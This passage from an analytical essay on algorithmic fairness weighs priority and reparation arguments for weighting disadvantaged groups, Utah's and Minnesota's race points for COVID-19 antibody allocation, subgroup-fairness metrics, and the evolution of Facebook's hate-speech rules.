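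Lazar and Stone ask developers to collect better data and work harder on accuracy for disadvantaged groups, but their conclusion does not permit adjusting predictions towards a result developers think just. They warn that doing so may bypass the democratic process, and they consider just outcomes and procedures more important than just predictions. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) compares two algorithms that both track crime patterns and both burden groups unevenly, and argues that predictive justice, like its rivals, cannot fully explain why the two seem morally different.

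### Repair

In *Algorithmic Reparation*, Davis, Williams and Yang (2021) go much further and reject parity as a goal. They argue that parity suits a society where everyone starts out equal, but that in an unequal society it lets old inequalities back in through the data. They want systems that direct resources to people whom institutions have systematically denied them. Legal reparation normally requires a culprit, a victim and a provable link between them. Davis and colleagues drop that requirement because oppression mostly works through rules, habits and policies with no single offender.

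Davis and colleagues first discuss a recruitment tool that Amazon developed in 2014 without using applicants' gender. The tool learned from ten years of records of a mostly male workforce and marked down applicants who had attended a women's college, and Amazon eventually retired it. Davis and colleagues would instead make gender a central variable, give women, trans and non-binary applicants extra weight, and perhaps lower scores for traits associated with stereotypical white masculinity. In criminal justice, they suggest a higher risk cut-off for Black defendants and adjustments for over-policing. They would rather employers not use machine learning in hiring at all if they can't achieve such ends.

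Some of this weighting only corrects the data. If police arrest Black residents more often for the same conduct, adjusting for this makes a risk score more accurate, so anyone who wants accurate scores has a reason to do it. Raising the cut-off further, once the data are corrected, is repair in the full sense, because other people then bear a burden to make up for a wrong. Davis and Williams (2026) have since expanded the argument into a book, *The Injustice of Fairness*, which replaces fairness with redress.

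*The AI Fairness Myth* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025) also calls for preferential treatment of historically disadvantaged minorities. It cites Rawls's difference principle, under which inequalities must benefit the least advantaged, and Ronald Dworkin's view that a state should compensate people for bad luck. Neither principle is enough to support this conclusion, because Rawls's least advantaged are the people who have the least now, and Dworkin's unlucky people include a poor child from the majority. The argument also needs the premise that historically disadvantaged minorities are the worst off today, which is often true but has to be checked.

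Nepomuceno and Petrillo also report a review of 194 studies, 63% of which concluded that affirmative action had improved education, employment or political results for the minorities it targeted. This is good evidence that preferences can help their recipients, though a count of studies doesn't show how large the benefit is or how much the preferences harm others. They propose favouring certain groups until everyone has equal chances, but have not yet validated this approach. The extra weight would therefore end once the groups were no longer disadvantaged, even though they were chosen because of their history.

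### Where the arguments disagree

In the welfare office example, the false positive rate after the new data source was 16% for group B and 9% for group A, which officials had treated with suspicion for decades. If being worse off means a higher risk of a pointless check, the priority argument now favours group B. The repair argument still favours group A, since one year of lower error rates does not make up for decades of suspicion. Lazar and Stone's principle depends on which groups are systematically disadvantaged in society. If only group A is, the principle gives the office no reason to improve the model for group B, even though group B now suffers more false flags.

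The office might also deal for the first time with a group of newly arrived refugees who are poor and shut out of most jobs. Priority and predictive justice both favour them, but the office owes them no repair in the ordinary sense because it has done them no wrong. Repair, unlike priority, can justify paying someone who is wealthy. In 1988 the United States Congress approved payments of $20,000 to each surviving Japanese American whom the government had interned during the Second World War, whether or not they were poor.

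Priority thus supports weighting groups by their present disadvantage, while repair supports giving weight to specific named groups. Predictive justice gives some support to both approaches, because its forward-looking reason applies to whichever groups society disadvantages now and its backward-looking reason depends on history. A framework based on both history and concern for the least advantaged needs a rule for which takes precedence when they favor different groups.

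### Points for race in COVID-19 treatment

Few public bodies have written an explicit weight for race into a formula. Utah and Minnesota did so in 2021, when they were short of monoclonal antibodies, a treatment that helps keep people with COVID-19 out of hospital.

The Utah Crisis Standards of Care Workgroup (2021), a committee of physicians, pharmacists and ethics experts, published its scoring system in *Utah Crisis Standards of Care Monoclonal Antibody Allocation Guidelines*. The Minnesota Department of Health (2021) described Minnesota's system in *Ethical Framework for Allocation of Monoclonal Antibodies during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, and the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy quotes the full Minnesota list of points. The main entries were as follows ("BIPOC" stands for Black, Indigenous and other people of colour).

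| | Utah, September 2021 | Minnesota, December 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnicity | 2 (non-white or Hispanic) | 2 (BIPOC) |
| Age | 0.5 per decade (3.5 at 61–70) | 2 at 65 or over |
| Male sex | 1 | 0 |
| Diabetes | 2 | 2 |
| Chronic kidney disease | 1 | 3 |
| Weakened immune system | 2 | 4 |
| Pregnancy | eligible without a score | 4 |
| Points needed | 5 if unvaccinated, 8.5 if vaccinated | 4 for the top priority group |

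In Utah, being non-white or Hispanic counted as much as diabetes or 40 years of age. In neither state was it enough alone.

The medical reason was that race predicted severe illness even among otherwise similar patients. Committee members wrote in a State of Utah email, *CSCs for Monoclonal Antibodies* (2021), that they had studied more than 100,000 infected people and found that people of colour were 35–50% more likely to go to hospital, after accounting for age, gender, symptoms, chronic conditions and geography. The Star Tribune's *Minnesota removes race as factor in rationing COVID-19 antibody treatment* (2022) reports that Minnesota relied on a University of Minnesota study with a similar finding.

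If Utah gave points for race only because race helped to predict who would need a hospital stay, the points gave no group extra moral weight, since preventing a stay counted the same for everyone. Lazar and Stone's principle also supports including race on predictive grounds, because a score without it would underestimate the danger to patients of colour. But Utah's workgroup also gave an ethical reason. It described crowded housing, essential jobs and poor access to care as structural inequities, and presented the points as one way to reduce the resulting disparities.

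The workgroup's figures can be used to estimate roughly how much each reason contributed. For each cut-off, it reported how many patients scored at least that much and what share of them went to hospital. Subtracting neighbouring rows shows that about 11% of patients who scored between 7 and 8 went to hospital, against about 20% of those who scored between 9 and 10. A two-point difference therefore corresponded to nearly double the risk, and a one-point difference to an increase of about 36%. On that scale, an excess risk of 35–50% is worth one point or slightly more. The rest of the two points may reflect the ethical reason or just a preference for round numbers. The estimate is crude because the risk table and the 35–50% figure come from different sets of patients, but it shows how an operator could separate a prediction from a moral weight.

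By January 2022, Utah had raised the cut-off for unvaccinated patients to 7.5 because weekly supplies had dropped from as many as 1,300 courses to between 500 and 800. An unvaccinated 65-year-old woman with diabetes and no other risk factor scored 5.5 if she was white and 7.5 if she was Latina, so she qualified only if she was Latina.

On 12 January America First Legal, a conservative advocacy group, threatened to sue Utah and Minnesota, arguing that skin colour "is not a medical condition akin to hypertension, heart disease, or obesity". Age and sex are not medical conditions either, and the group did not object to Utah's point for men. Minnesota switched to a score without race the same day, though officials were already planning to revise the score because of the shortage. Utah dropped both race and sex on 21 January, citing "legal concerns", as The Salt Lake Tribune reported in *Utah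 eliminates race and sex as factors in monoclonal antibody COVID treatments* (2022).

New medical evidence did not prompt Utah's decision on race. In the state's updated figures, hospital stays were less strongly linked to sex but apparently more strongly linked to race. In the revised rules, *Utah Crisis Standards of Care Scarce COVID Therapeutics Allocation Guidelines* (2022), the workgroup again reported a significantly higher risk among some racial and ethnic groups. It also lowered the unvaccinated cut-off to 6, so neither 65-year-old woman would now qualify by her score.

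### What group averages hide

Utah's category combined people with very different levels of risk. In the state's January figures, as The Salt Lake Tribune reported them, the excess risk ranged from at least 40% among Latinos and 50% among Asian Americans to 80% among Indigenous people and 130% among Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders. By the rough conversion above, 40% is worth about one point and 130% nearly three, so the two points that everyone in the category received were too many for Latinos and too few for Pacific Islanders. Within each group, a surgeon with a spacious house received the same two points as a meat packer who shared a bedroom, while a white meat packer who shared a bedroom received none.

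A formula that gives priority to the worst-off group can favor well-off people over people who are much worse off. Suppose group A averages 50 units of welfare, with half its members at 20 and half at 80. Group B averages 60, with nine-tenths of its members at 66 and one-tenth at 6. Group A has the lower average, so the formula gives extra weight to its members at 80 and no extra weight to the members of group B at 6. Differences within a single intersectional group can also be wide in practice. *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (Tang, London and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in California census data, African American women's median income was $38,000 in the least deprived areas and $18,800 in the most deprived.

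This objection succeeds against the priority argument whenever the operator has good information about individuals. Parfit's view is about persons, and a group average is only a substitute for knowing how each person is doing. In *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024) suggest a better use for group comparisons. An operator first decides how benefits should go to individuals, then compares groups to see whether the inevitable departures from that plan fall more heavily on some groups. The comparison can reveal a fault without determining which individuals deserve extra help.

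The argument for repairing past wrongs is less vulnerable to the objection that some members of a group are well off, because some wrongs affect rich and poor members alike. If officials investigated a prosperous family for years because of its surname, the family has a complaint despite its income. But the complaint depends on what happened to that family, and giving extra weight to everyone with the surname will also benefit people who arrived in the country last year and could not have been investigated for years.

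### History does not fix a number

Even if everyone agreed that the welfare office wronged group A, that history would support a weight above one but would not settle whether it should be 1.1 or 2. The office's proposed repair of the model goes ahead only if the weight is above about 1.17. Davis and colleagues give no figure either. Parfit's priority view has the same gap, since it gives no reason to prefer *k* = 2 to *k* = 3, and the two values select different systems in the training example.

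One response is to raise the weight until the groups have equal chances. This target then determines the weight, though history was supposed to. If the gap has causes that the system can't affect, such as poor schools, the weight would also have to keep rising. The 1988 payments avoided this problem because they were a fixed sum, so the programme could end once the government had paid it. An algorithm's weight applies to every new case, so nobody will know when it has made up for a past wrong unless someone tracks the total. Tracking becomes harder still if an employer, a bank and a landlord each apply a full weight for the same wrong.

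People who favour reparation also disagree about its purpose. Zhang (2023), in *Redress and worldmaking*, notes that the definition of reparation is philosophically contested and compares approaches to it in housing. If the purpose is to compensate for a loss, the size of the loss should determine the total. The right weight depends instead on what would work now if the purpose is to build a fairer society, and two groups with the same history might then need different weights.

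None of this shows that the right weight is 1. An operator who can't say whether a group's weight should be 1.5 or 2 can't use that uncertainty alone to justify a weight of 1. The operator also doesn't always need an exact figure, because every plausible weight may lead to the same decision.

### Categories that miss the cause

Giving extra weight to race may help the wrong people if the disadvantage has a different source. Tang and colleagues model this in college admissions. Applicants come from a rich region or a poor one, and minority applicants are relatively more concentrated in the poor region because of past injustice. Preparation for college depends only on the region, so race makes no difference to preparation within each region. The college then reserves more places for minority applicants than their share of the applicant pool.

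An applicant from the poor region who does not belong to the minority has had the same bad schooling as minority neighbours but gets no reserved place, and must compete with better-prepared applicants from the rich region for the rest. Tang and colleagues prove that this applicant will face a higher cut-off than a minority applicant from the rich region unless

max F(rich)/F(poor) ≥ η / (1 + (1 − η) × *m*/*n*)

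The left side measures regional inequality as how many times more likely applicants from the rich region are to reach a given score, taken at the score where that ratio is largest. On the right, η is the quota's size relative to the minority's share of applicants, *m* is the number of minority applicants, and *n* is the number of other applicants. The right side equals the minority's admission rate divided by everyone else's.

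Suppose 200 minority applicants and 800 others compete for 100 places. A proportional quota would reserve 20 places for minority applicants. If the college doubles it to 40, it admits 20% of minority applicants and 7.5% of the others, a ratio of 2.67. If rich-region applicants are at most twice as likely as poor-region applicants to reach any score, their advantage is below that ratio, and the poor-region applicant faces the higher cut-off. If they are three times as likely at some score, the college may be able to avoid this. Tang and colleagues call the result a paradox because the quota becomes more likely to do this harm as regional injustice eases.

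The paradox depends on cut-offs that vary by region. If the college used one cut-off for all minority applicants and another for everybody else, the poor-region applicant would face the higher one under any quota above the proportional 20, however unequal the regions were. With either approach, a quota based on race alone leaves out people of other races who suffered the same deprivation.

This applies to real colleges only to the extent that race makes no difference within a region. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they set aside discrimination inside schools and regions. If teachers in the poor region expect less of minority pupils, some extra weight for those pupils would address a cause of their disadvantage. The paper's data don't settle whether race matters within a region. In one American health system with a uniform screening guideline, white women in poor areas had their first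 breast-cancer screening on average more than three years later than white women in rich areas. This is strong evidence that place matters, but testing whether race also matters would require comparing women of different races within the same area.

Baumann and colleagues try to exclude irrelevant categories by including only groups whose membership is plausibly a direct or indirect cause of inequality. Race could pass that test in the admissions model because past injustice sorted families into regions by race, but region would still be the better target. A stricter test would select the category that best identifies the people affected by the cause.

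Both states relied more on place after dropping the points for race. Utah promised to put treatments in locations that communities of color could easily reach, and Minnesota sent more antiviral pills to areas that poverty and other factors made more vulnerable to COVID-19. Place is closer than race to some of the causes Utah's workgroup had listed, such as crowded housing and poor access to care. But using place still means relying on an average for the area, so a rich household in a poor district benefits too.

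## Whether any weighting is neutral

When Utah removed race from its antibody score, it stopped giving patients credit for a race-related risk that its own workgroup still reported. Someone who had objected to the points could call the new score neutral, while a patient of colour who now fell just short could answer that the state had only changed whom it favoured. One argument takes the patient's side and extends it to every fairness framework:

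1. A framework must settle which groups to list, what to measure, what to compare each group with, and how to combine the results.
2. Each of these choices favours some groups over others.
3. So a framework that declines to rank groups ranks them anyway.

An operator who declines to rank may have no opinion on whose disadvantage matters more, but an observer can still work out which weights would lead to the same actions. If the welfare office keeps its common cut-off, it acts as if group A's weight were below the break-even figure of about 1.17. Officials who weighted the groups equally would keep the cut-off, but so would officials who cared nothing for group A. "Ranks them anyway" can therefore only mean that the office has decided whose claims to meet, whatever its staff believe.

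Leaving a system alone may not be neutral. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2024) describes the case of Breeze, a dating app that considered changing its algorithm to recommend dark-skinned and non-Dutch users as often as everyone else. The developers asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether this would be preferential treatment. The Institute said no, and told Breeze that it was obliged to take measures.

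### Which groups to list

A group that a framework doesn't list has, in effect, a weight of zero. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, looked at the records behind the COMPAS dispute. The sheriff's office in Broward County had sorted defendants into Black, white, Hispanic, Asian, Native American and Other, and a ProPublica journalist who worked on the analysis did not know how the county assigned people to these categories. Unlike the US census, the county had no category for Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders. In Utah's COVID-19 figures, this group had the highest excess risk, which records with Broward's categories could not have shown.

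Merging groups can hide a disparity too. Suppose the welfare office's single category for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants contains 900 people of one origin, with a false positive rate of 10%, and 100 of another, with a rate of 25%. The combined rate is 11.5%, so the category would meet a 15% limit even though the smaller group exceeds it. Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022), in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, recommend evaluating a model on as many groups as can be identified in the data. Common practice at the time fell far short of this. Of 26 widely cited papers proposing fairness algorithms, only 16 had methods that could handle more than two groups, and only seven reported results for more than one kind of attribute.

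Many operators hold no data on disability or sexual orientation, so they can't calculate disparities for those groups. A report that lists only measured disparities will seem to show that those groups face none. The office could at least write "unknown" in their rows of the table.

Even with complete records, someone still has to decide how finely to divide people. Harper, King and colleagues (2010), in *Implicit Value Judgments in the Measurement of Health Inequalities*, compared life expectancy across American states and counties between 1969–1973 and 1999–2003. By the same measure, inequality rose by 9.5% between states and fell by 10.4% between counties, so an official could truthfully report either a rise or a fall.

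### What to measure

Suppose a hospital wants to offer extra support to the patients who need it most, and predicts need from past healthcare costs. If discrimination has kept some patients away from doctors, they will have cost less than equally ill patients who got care. A model could predict everyone's costs perfectly and still rank those patients too low. Weerts and colleagues suggest checking costs against a more direct sign of need, such as the number of active chronic conditions. If the two don't match well, the hospital has a reason to stop using costs that doesn't depend on which group anyone wants to help.

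Evidence doesn't always settle what to measure. Health economists often count the years of healthy life that a treatment adds. *Challenges and Limitations in Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, a literature review, warns that this may implicitly discriminate against poor, elderly and disabled people. If two patients would each live another 20 years with treatment, one in full health gains 20 healthy years, while one with a disability that the formula values at 0.7 of full health gains 14. Counting lives saved would treat them equally, but it would also treat saving someone who would live one more year the same as saving a child, and no further data could show which method is right.

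### What to compare with

In 1990 the death rate from prostate cancer in the United States was 2.18 times as high among Black men as among white men, and by 2005 it was 2.38 times as high. Meanwhile, the difference between the two rates fell from 42.3 to 31.3 deaths per 100,000. Harper and colleagues use these figures to show that relative inequality can grow while absolute inequality shrinks. They add that anyone who reports only the ratio implicitly endorses the view that equality matters regardless of how many people die. Asada (2010) disputes this interpretation in *On the Choice of Absolute or Relative Inequality Measures*, arguing that someone who cares only about inequality within one population can use either measure. Whoever is right, the choice of measure determines whether inequality appears to have grown or shrunk in this case.

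The choice of reference point can also determine whether measured inequality rises or falls. Harper and colleagues imagine four equally large groups with smoking rates of 50, 40, 30 and 10%. The third group's rate then rises to 40%, while the others stay the same. They measure inequality by averaging the groups' gaps from a reference rate and dividing by that rate. Inequality rises by 11.1% if the reference is the lowest group rate, but falls by 7.1% if it is the population average.

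The index falls only because it divides by the average, which has risen from 32.5% to 35%. The four gaps from the average add up to 50 percentage points both before and after the change. An index that improves when one group gets worse and no group gets better is a poor guide for a health department, whichever group the department cares about.

### How to combine the results

An operator that has measured a disparity for each group can weight every group equally or every person equally. With *G* groups and *N* people, weighting groups equally gives each member of a group of *n* people a weight of 1/(*G* × *n*), while weighting people equally gives everyone 1/*N*. These weights match only if *n* = *N*/*G* for every group, so no formula can be equal in both ways when groups differ in size.

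For example, a repair might spare ten of the 100 error-free applicants in a small group and burden 99 of the 9,900 in a large one. The small group's false positive rate would fall by ten percentage points and the large group's would rise by one. The office should make the repair if it weights the groups equally, but not if it weights persons equally, because the repair would harm 99 people to spare ten.

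In the United States Congress, the Senate gives each state equal weight, while the House of Representatives weights states by population. Harper and colleagues give arguments for each method. If a state or a racial group matters in its own right, its size seems irrelevant. But if only people matter, equal weighting is hard to justify. Weighting counties equally would count each of the roughly 20,000 residents of Lamoille County, Vermont, 500 times as much as each of the ten million in Los Angeles County. In their data, inequality between counties rose by 21.2% on an unweighted measure and fell by 10.4% on a weighted one. Weighting may not explain the whole difference, because the two formulas also use different reference points and only one uses logarithms.

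Drawing lots, which the office might do when it can't rank two claims, does not avoid the problem. Phillips-Brown (2023), in *Algorithmic neutrality*, imagines a newspaper that can interview one of six presidential candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans. If it draws lots among all six, there is a two-in-three chance that it interviews a Republican. If it first draws a party and then one of that party's candidates, each Democrat has a one-in-four chance and each Republican one in eight. The newspaper can be neutral between candidates or between parties, but not both. The welfare office would likewise have to decide whether to draw lots among groups or among applicants.

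Some formulas contain weights that their users may never notice. The concentration index, a common measure of how illness varies with social position, by default weights the health of the poorest person at 2, the person in the middle at 1 and the richest at 0. Harper and colleagues found that most studies use this setting without discussing it, though it is as much a value judgement as any other. *When the technical is also normative*, a later assessment of such indices, warns that analysts may present whichever one best supports their chosen conclusion. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) notes that several natural ways of combining disparities agree for two groups but diverge for three or more, so analysts comparing more than two groups have more formulas to choose from.

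### Subgroup fairness and population share

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, set out to protect intersectional groups that checks on single attributes miss. They couldn't demand parity for every conceivable group, because a critic can always define a group after the event as "the people this system got wrong". Their definition, subgroup fairness, instead covers a specified collection of groups, which may be very large, and requires for each one that

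α × β ≤ γ

For false positives, β is the gap between the group's false positive rate and the overall rate. α is the share of all applicants who both belong to the group and have no error in their papers, and γ is a limit the operator chooses.

Multiplying α × β by the number of applicants gives how many more of the group's members the system wrongly flags than it would at the overall rate. With 10,000 applicants and a γ of 1%, no group may have more than 100 extra false flags. The rule counts each extra false flag once, whoever receives it, so it weights each person equally. Dividing γ by α shows the rule's effect on groups of different sizes.

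| Error-free members, out of 10,000 applicants | α | Largest gap allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50% | 2 points |
| 1,000 | 10% | 10 points |
| 200 | 2% | 50 points |
| 100 | 1% | 100 points |

A gap can't exceed 100 points, so the last group has no protection. The office could wrongly check all 100 of that group's error-free members and still pass.

Kearns and colleagues justify including α on statistical grounds, because nobody can reliably estimate the error rate of a very small group. This is a good reason for caution about a group of five people, but a weaker reason for using the group's share of the population, since 1% of ten million applicants is 100,000 people, enough for a very precise estimate. With γ set at 1%, the formula still allows a gap of any size for that group, unless the operator lowers γ as the data accumulate.

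In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) object that the formula lowers the standard for groups that may most need protection. If one group is *c* times smaller than another, a system can treat it up to *c* times worse and still count as fair. They add that disadvantaged groups are often missing from data, so a group can look much smaller to an auditor than it is.

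They also argue that the rule discourages operators from collecting data. In their example, a model performs at 0.85 overall and at 0.15 for a minority, a gap of 0.7. If the minority makes up 0.01 of the data, multiplying the gap by that share gives 0.007. If the operator collects more data on the minority and raises its share to 0.2, the result is 0.14 (the paper misprints this as 0.014). With a limit of 0.05, the model passes before the operator collects the extra data and fails afterward, although it treats people the same way.

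To test this, Himmelreich and colleagues trained models on standard datasets with increasing amounts of data. When they added people only from a small group, the product rose for every small group in two of the four datasets they discuss, and for nearly all of them, at least initially, in the other two. When they enlarged the whole dataset, the product stayed about the same or tended to fall. So the perverse incentive arises only when an operator samples one small group more heavily, though an operator worried about that group would do this. An auditor can remove the incentive by taking α from the applicant population, as the formal definition does, rather than from the enlarged sample, but that would not help a group whose true share is 1%.

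### Minimal justice

Himmelreich and colleagues propose a condition called minimal justice, which they summarize as "don't disadvantage the disadvantaged". A fairness measure must give groups that are worse off, such as those facing structural injustice, at least as much weight as other groups. Equal weight for every group satisfies this condition, so someone who rejects all extra weight for oppressed groups can still accept it. The condition is therefore much weaker than the priority view or the case for repair.

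Subgroup fairness breaks this condition only when the small groups are also disadvantaged. Its formula contains no reference to history or power. It gives the same low weight to errors that harm a small group of millionaires as to errors that harm an equally small group of refugees, and more weight to errors that harm women, who are about half of most populations. Wang and colleagues nonetheless object to weighting groups by frequency, because it gives less weight to the underrepresented groups that intersectional fairness should arguably focus on.

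Equal concern for persons can mean counting each harm once or protecting each person from the same level of risk. A defender of subgroup fairness can argue that it already treats persons equally in the first sense, since each extra false flag adds one to the total. Minimal justice fits the second sense. An applicant with correct papers mostly cares about her own risk, and if the office flags 55% of people like her and 5% of everyone else, it is little comfort that her group is too small to raise the total much.

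Giving every group the same standard doesn't finish the job, because someone must still bear the uncertainty about small groups. Himmelreich and colleagues describe two tests. The optimist's test assumes that a model is good enough until the data show otherwise, and the pessimist's test assumes the reverse. Both use a margin of error of

1.64 × √(*m*(1 − *m*)/*n*)

where *m* is the model's measured accuracy for a group and *n* is the number of people tested. Suppose the standard is 70% accuracy. A model that is 60% accurate on 1,000 people fails the optimist's test, because even the top of the range is 62.5%. With the same accuracy on 25 people it passes, because the range now reaches 76.1%. The pessimist's test errs the other way, and would refuse to certify a model that is 80% accurate on 25 people, since the true figure could be as low as 66.9%.

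Himmelreich and colleagues say that both tests satisfy minimal justice because the 70% standard is the same for everybody. But in practice, the optimist's test lets a model serve a small group worse than it could serve a large one, which resembles their own complaint about subgroup fairness. The difference is that this allowance shrinks as the auditor tests more people.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a measure that is optimistic in the same way. It subtracts from each group's gap the margin of error, which is the amount chance could explain, then averages the remainders, weighting every group equally. A gap of 12 points counts as 2 if the margin is 10, and as 0 if the margin is 13. As a group grows, its margin shrinks roughly in proportion to the square root of its size, so a group 100 times smaller has a margin about ten times as wide, whereas subgroup fairness would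 allow it a gap 100 times as wide.

A test that requires proof of bias may never detect it against the smallest groups because, as Ferrara points out, a group of a few people may provide no conclusive evidence however badly a system treats them. If the office flags 40% of all applicants, the chance that it would flag all three members of a group by luck is 0.4³, or 6.4%. That is above the conventional 5% threshold, so no result for that group could count as proof. Under the pessimist's test, the same group could block every model. An auditor has to accept one of these outcomes or leave the group out of the statistics and examine its cases one by one.

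### Three senses of "neutral"

The argument that no ranking is neutral is well supported so far, since every choice made a difference to someone. Whether this rules out neutrality depends on what "neutral" means. A framework might be neutral because it applies the same rule to every group, because it affects every group equally, or because it rests on reasons that nobody could reject as partisan.

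No weighting is neutral in its effects, because whichever rule the operator adopts will leave some group worse off than another available rule would have. This is true of nearly all rules, including ones that few people resent. A speed limit outside a school does more for children on foot than for drivers, but it would be odd to call it biased towards children. A complaint against a framework therefore has to show more than unequal effects.

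An operator can apply the same rule to everyone. One test is whether the verdict stays the same when two groups' names are swapped and all the numbers stay with the same people. A common cut-off, an equal limit for each group and subgroup fairness all pass, and Facebook's old hate-speech rules met the same ideal by protecting every race and sex alike. But many rules pass, and they can conflict. Equal weight per group and equal weight per person both pass, yet they led to opposite verdicts on the repair that spared ten people and burdened 99. An operator who says "we treat all groups the same" has ruled out weighting groups by name but has not explained the choice between the remaining rules.

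Phillips-Brown argues that search engines can't be neutral even in principle, because they aim to show relevant pages and relevance has several dimensions, such as how informative a page is and how well known its subject is. No weighting of these dimensions is privileged, so some other value must help decide the order. But another value is needed only when each page is ahead of the other on some dimension. A page about the basketball player LeBron James is more relevant to a search for his name than a philosopher's home page under any weighting.

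The same holds for disparities. In each of the face-analysis systems that Buolamwini and Gebru tested, darker-skinned women had the highest error rate, so a regulator could put those errors first without deciding how much each system matters. Other choices can be ruled out on ordinary grounds. Healthcare costs are a bad measure of need if sick people can't get care, and an inequality index shouldn't improve merely because more people smoke. People can accept these reasons whichever group they belong to. So even if no weighting is privileged, not all weightings are equally arbitrary.

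Some choices remain open even after the bad options are ruled out, probably including whether to give equal weight to each group or to each person. *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* (2025) argues that an overall verdict on an algorithm should be a weighted sum of its scores for fairness and accuracy, but deliberately takes no position on the weights. An operator can still avoid the suspicion of partisanship by fixing the weights before seeing which groups they help. It could also adopt a repair only if it passes under both weightings, as a bill must pass both chambers of Congress. But that would leave the present system in place whenever the two weightings disagree, which would favor those who do well under it.

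Defenders of symmetric rules can accept all this, because they rarely claim that their rules have equal effects. They claim that the rule is the same for everyone and that the reason for it is impartial, and the argument refutes neither claim. Phillips-Brown does identify a fair complaint against these defenders, using two imaginary political parties. One party's pages rank low however the search engine weighs relevance, so it has no grievance. The other's rank low only because the engine gives a lot of weight to how well known a party is, so it can ask why the operator did not use another weighting that was just as reasonable. A group that keeps losing under a symmetric rule can ask the same question, and calling the rule neutral doesn't answer it.

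A weight for a named group fails the swapping test by design, so its supporters have to justify it by the reasons behind it. Saying that group A deserves more because it is group A is plainly partisan, but the principle that an office should make amends to people it has wronged is not, because it would apply to any group the office had wronged and a member of group B could accept it. Group B's members might still dispute what the office did or how much it now owes.

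## Facebook's hate-speech rules: from equal treatment of targets to a ranking

Facebook, whose parent company took the name Meta in 2021, tried for years to apply the same hate-speech rule to attacks on every race and sex. Leaked documents describe the rule and the company's research into its effects, which makes this an unusually good test of a symmetric framework. *Hard Questions* (Allan, 2017), a public statement by a Facebook vice-president, defined hate speech as a direct attack on people based on race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sexual orientation, sex, gender, gender identity, or serious disability or disease. The definition did not include age or occupation.

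### Every trait had to be protected

A day later, *Facebook's secret censorship rules protect white men from hate speech* (Angwin and Grassegger, 2017) included a slide that Facebook used to train the people who review posts. Trainees had to say which of three groups the rules protected: female drivers, black children or white men. The correct answer was white men. The rules protected a group only if every trait that defined it was on a list of protected traits. Race and sex were on the list, so white men were protected. Age and driving were not, so female drivers and black children counted as "subsets", which users had much more freedom to attack.

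Adding a trait could therefore only remove protection. Reviewers had to delete a curse aimed at Black people, but could leave the same curse up if it was aimed at Black children. In 2017 an American congressman called for the killing of "radicalized" Muslims, and Facebook left the post up because it targeted a subset of Muslims. When the Boston poet Didi Delgado wrote that all white people are racist, Facebook deleted the post and disabled her account for a week. A person familiar with the rules told Angwin and Grassegger that the company had exempted subsets because some, such as female drivers, didn't seem especially sensitive.

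The law professor Danielle Citron objected that this approach would "protect the people who least need it". The slide is weaker evidence for that than it looks. The rules were the same for every race, which is one sense of "neutral", so they would also protect Black men and leave white children exposed. Black children fared worse than white children under them only if people attacked Black children more often, which is likely but can't be established from the slide. The slide does show that the rules handled intersectional groups badly, giving each group only as much protection as its least protected trait.

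The rules weren't fully symmetric either. After large numbers of Syrian refugees reached Europe, Facebook made migrants a "quasi-protected" group. Users could not call for violence against migrants or call them "filth", but they could call them "filthy" or demand their exclusion. In effect, Facebook ranked immigration status below race and religion but above age.

Facebook added age to its list after the report but still allowed attacks on poor children or Indian taxi drivers, according to ProPublica's *Facebook’s Uneven Enforcement of Hate Speech Rules*, a follow-up later that year. ProPublica also asked the company about 49 decisions that users thought were wrong, and Facebook admitted a mistake in 22 of them. Because readers had picked these cases as apparent mistakes, they are weak evidence of the overall error rate. The company later reversed its approach to subsets. The change log of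 Meta's policy, now called *Hateful Conduct*, includes early versions that protected "all subsets" except those described as having carried out violent or sexual crimes.

### The "worst of the worst"

In mid-2019 Facebook began letting software delete hate speech before a human reviewed it. Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly (2020), in *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments*, described an internal project to change what the software looked for. Dwoskin, Tiku and Timberg reported the research behind it in a second Washington Post article in November 2021. Employees called this research the "worst of the worst" project.

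The researchers showed 75 examples of hate speech to more than 10,000 Facebook users and asked how harmful each one was. Of the ten posts users rated worst, five attacked Black people and two attacked LGBTQ people. The other three were violent comments about women, Mexicans and white people. The researchers expected resistance from executives anxious not to offend conservatives, so they also visited white conservatives in Southern states. These people gave much the same answers.

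The software was mostly deleting expressions of contempt, disgust or claims of inferiority directed at white people and men. According to an internal document from April 2020, these made up roughly 90% of the "hate speech" subject to takedown, though it is unclear what period the figure covers. Yet the researchers had found that 55% of the content users reported as most harmful in 2019 was directed at Black people, Muslims, Jews and LGBTQ people.

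### Severity, frequency and detection

The 90% and the 55% describe different sets of posts, one subject to takedown and the other reported by users. They could both be correct even if the software made no mistakes, so comparing them does not show that it was biased in favour of white men.

The number of hateful posts that software deletes depends on how many users write and what share of those the software catches. Suppose users write 9,000 posts insulting men and 1,000 attacking Black people, and the software catches half of each. It deletes 4,500 and 500, so 90% of its deletions concern men. Now suppose users write 5,000 of each, and the software catches 90% of the insults to men and 10% of the attacks on Black people. It again deletes 4,500 and 500. The 90% figure alone doesn't show whether insults to men are more common or the software misses more of the attacks on Black people.

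The researchers' other findings suggest that both were at work. The software concentrated on fairly mild remarks such as "men are pigs", partly because they were common. It also consistently missed the most derogatory racist posts, partly because Facebook deliberately stopped it from deleting many slurs automatically. The software could not reliably tell an insult from a friendly use of the same word within the group. This restriction spared some Black and gay users from losing innocent posts, but it also left more slurs against them online.

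Facebook's published detection rate would not have revealed this problem. In Fox Business' *Facebook ditches racially neutral approach to policing hate speech*, a spokesperson put the rate at 95% "of the content we remove". That excludes slurs that are never removed, so the rate could be 95% even if the software missed most slurs.

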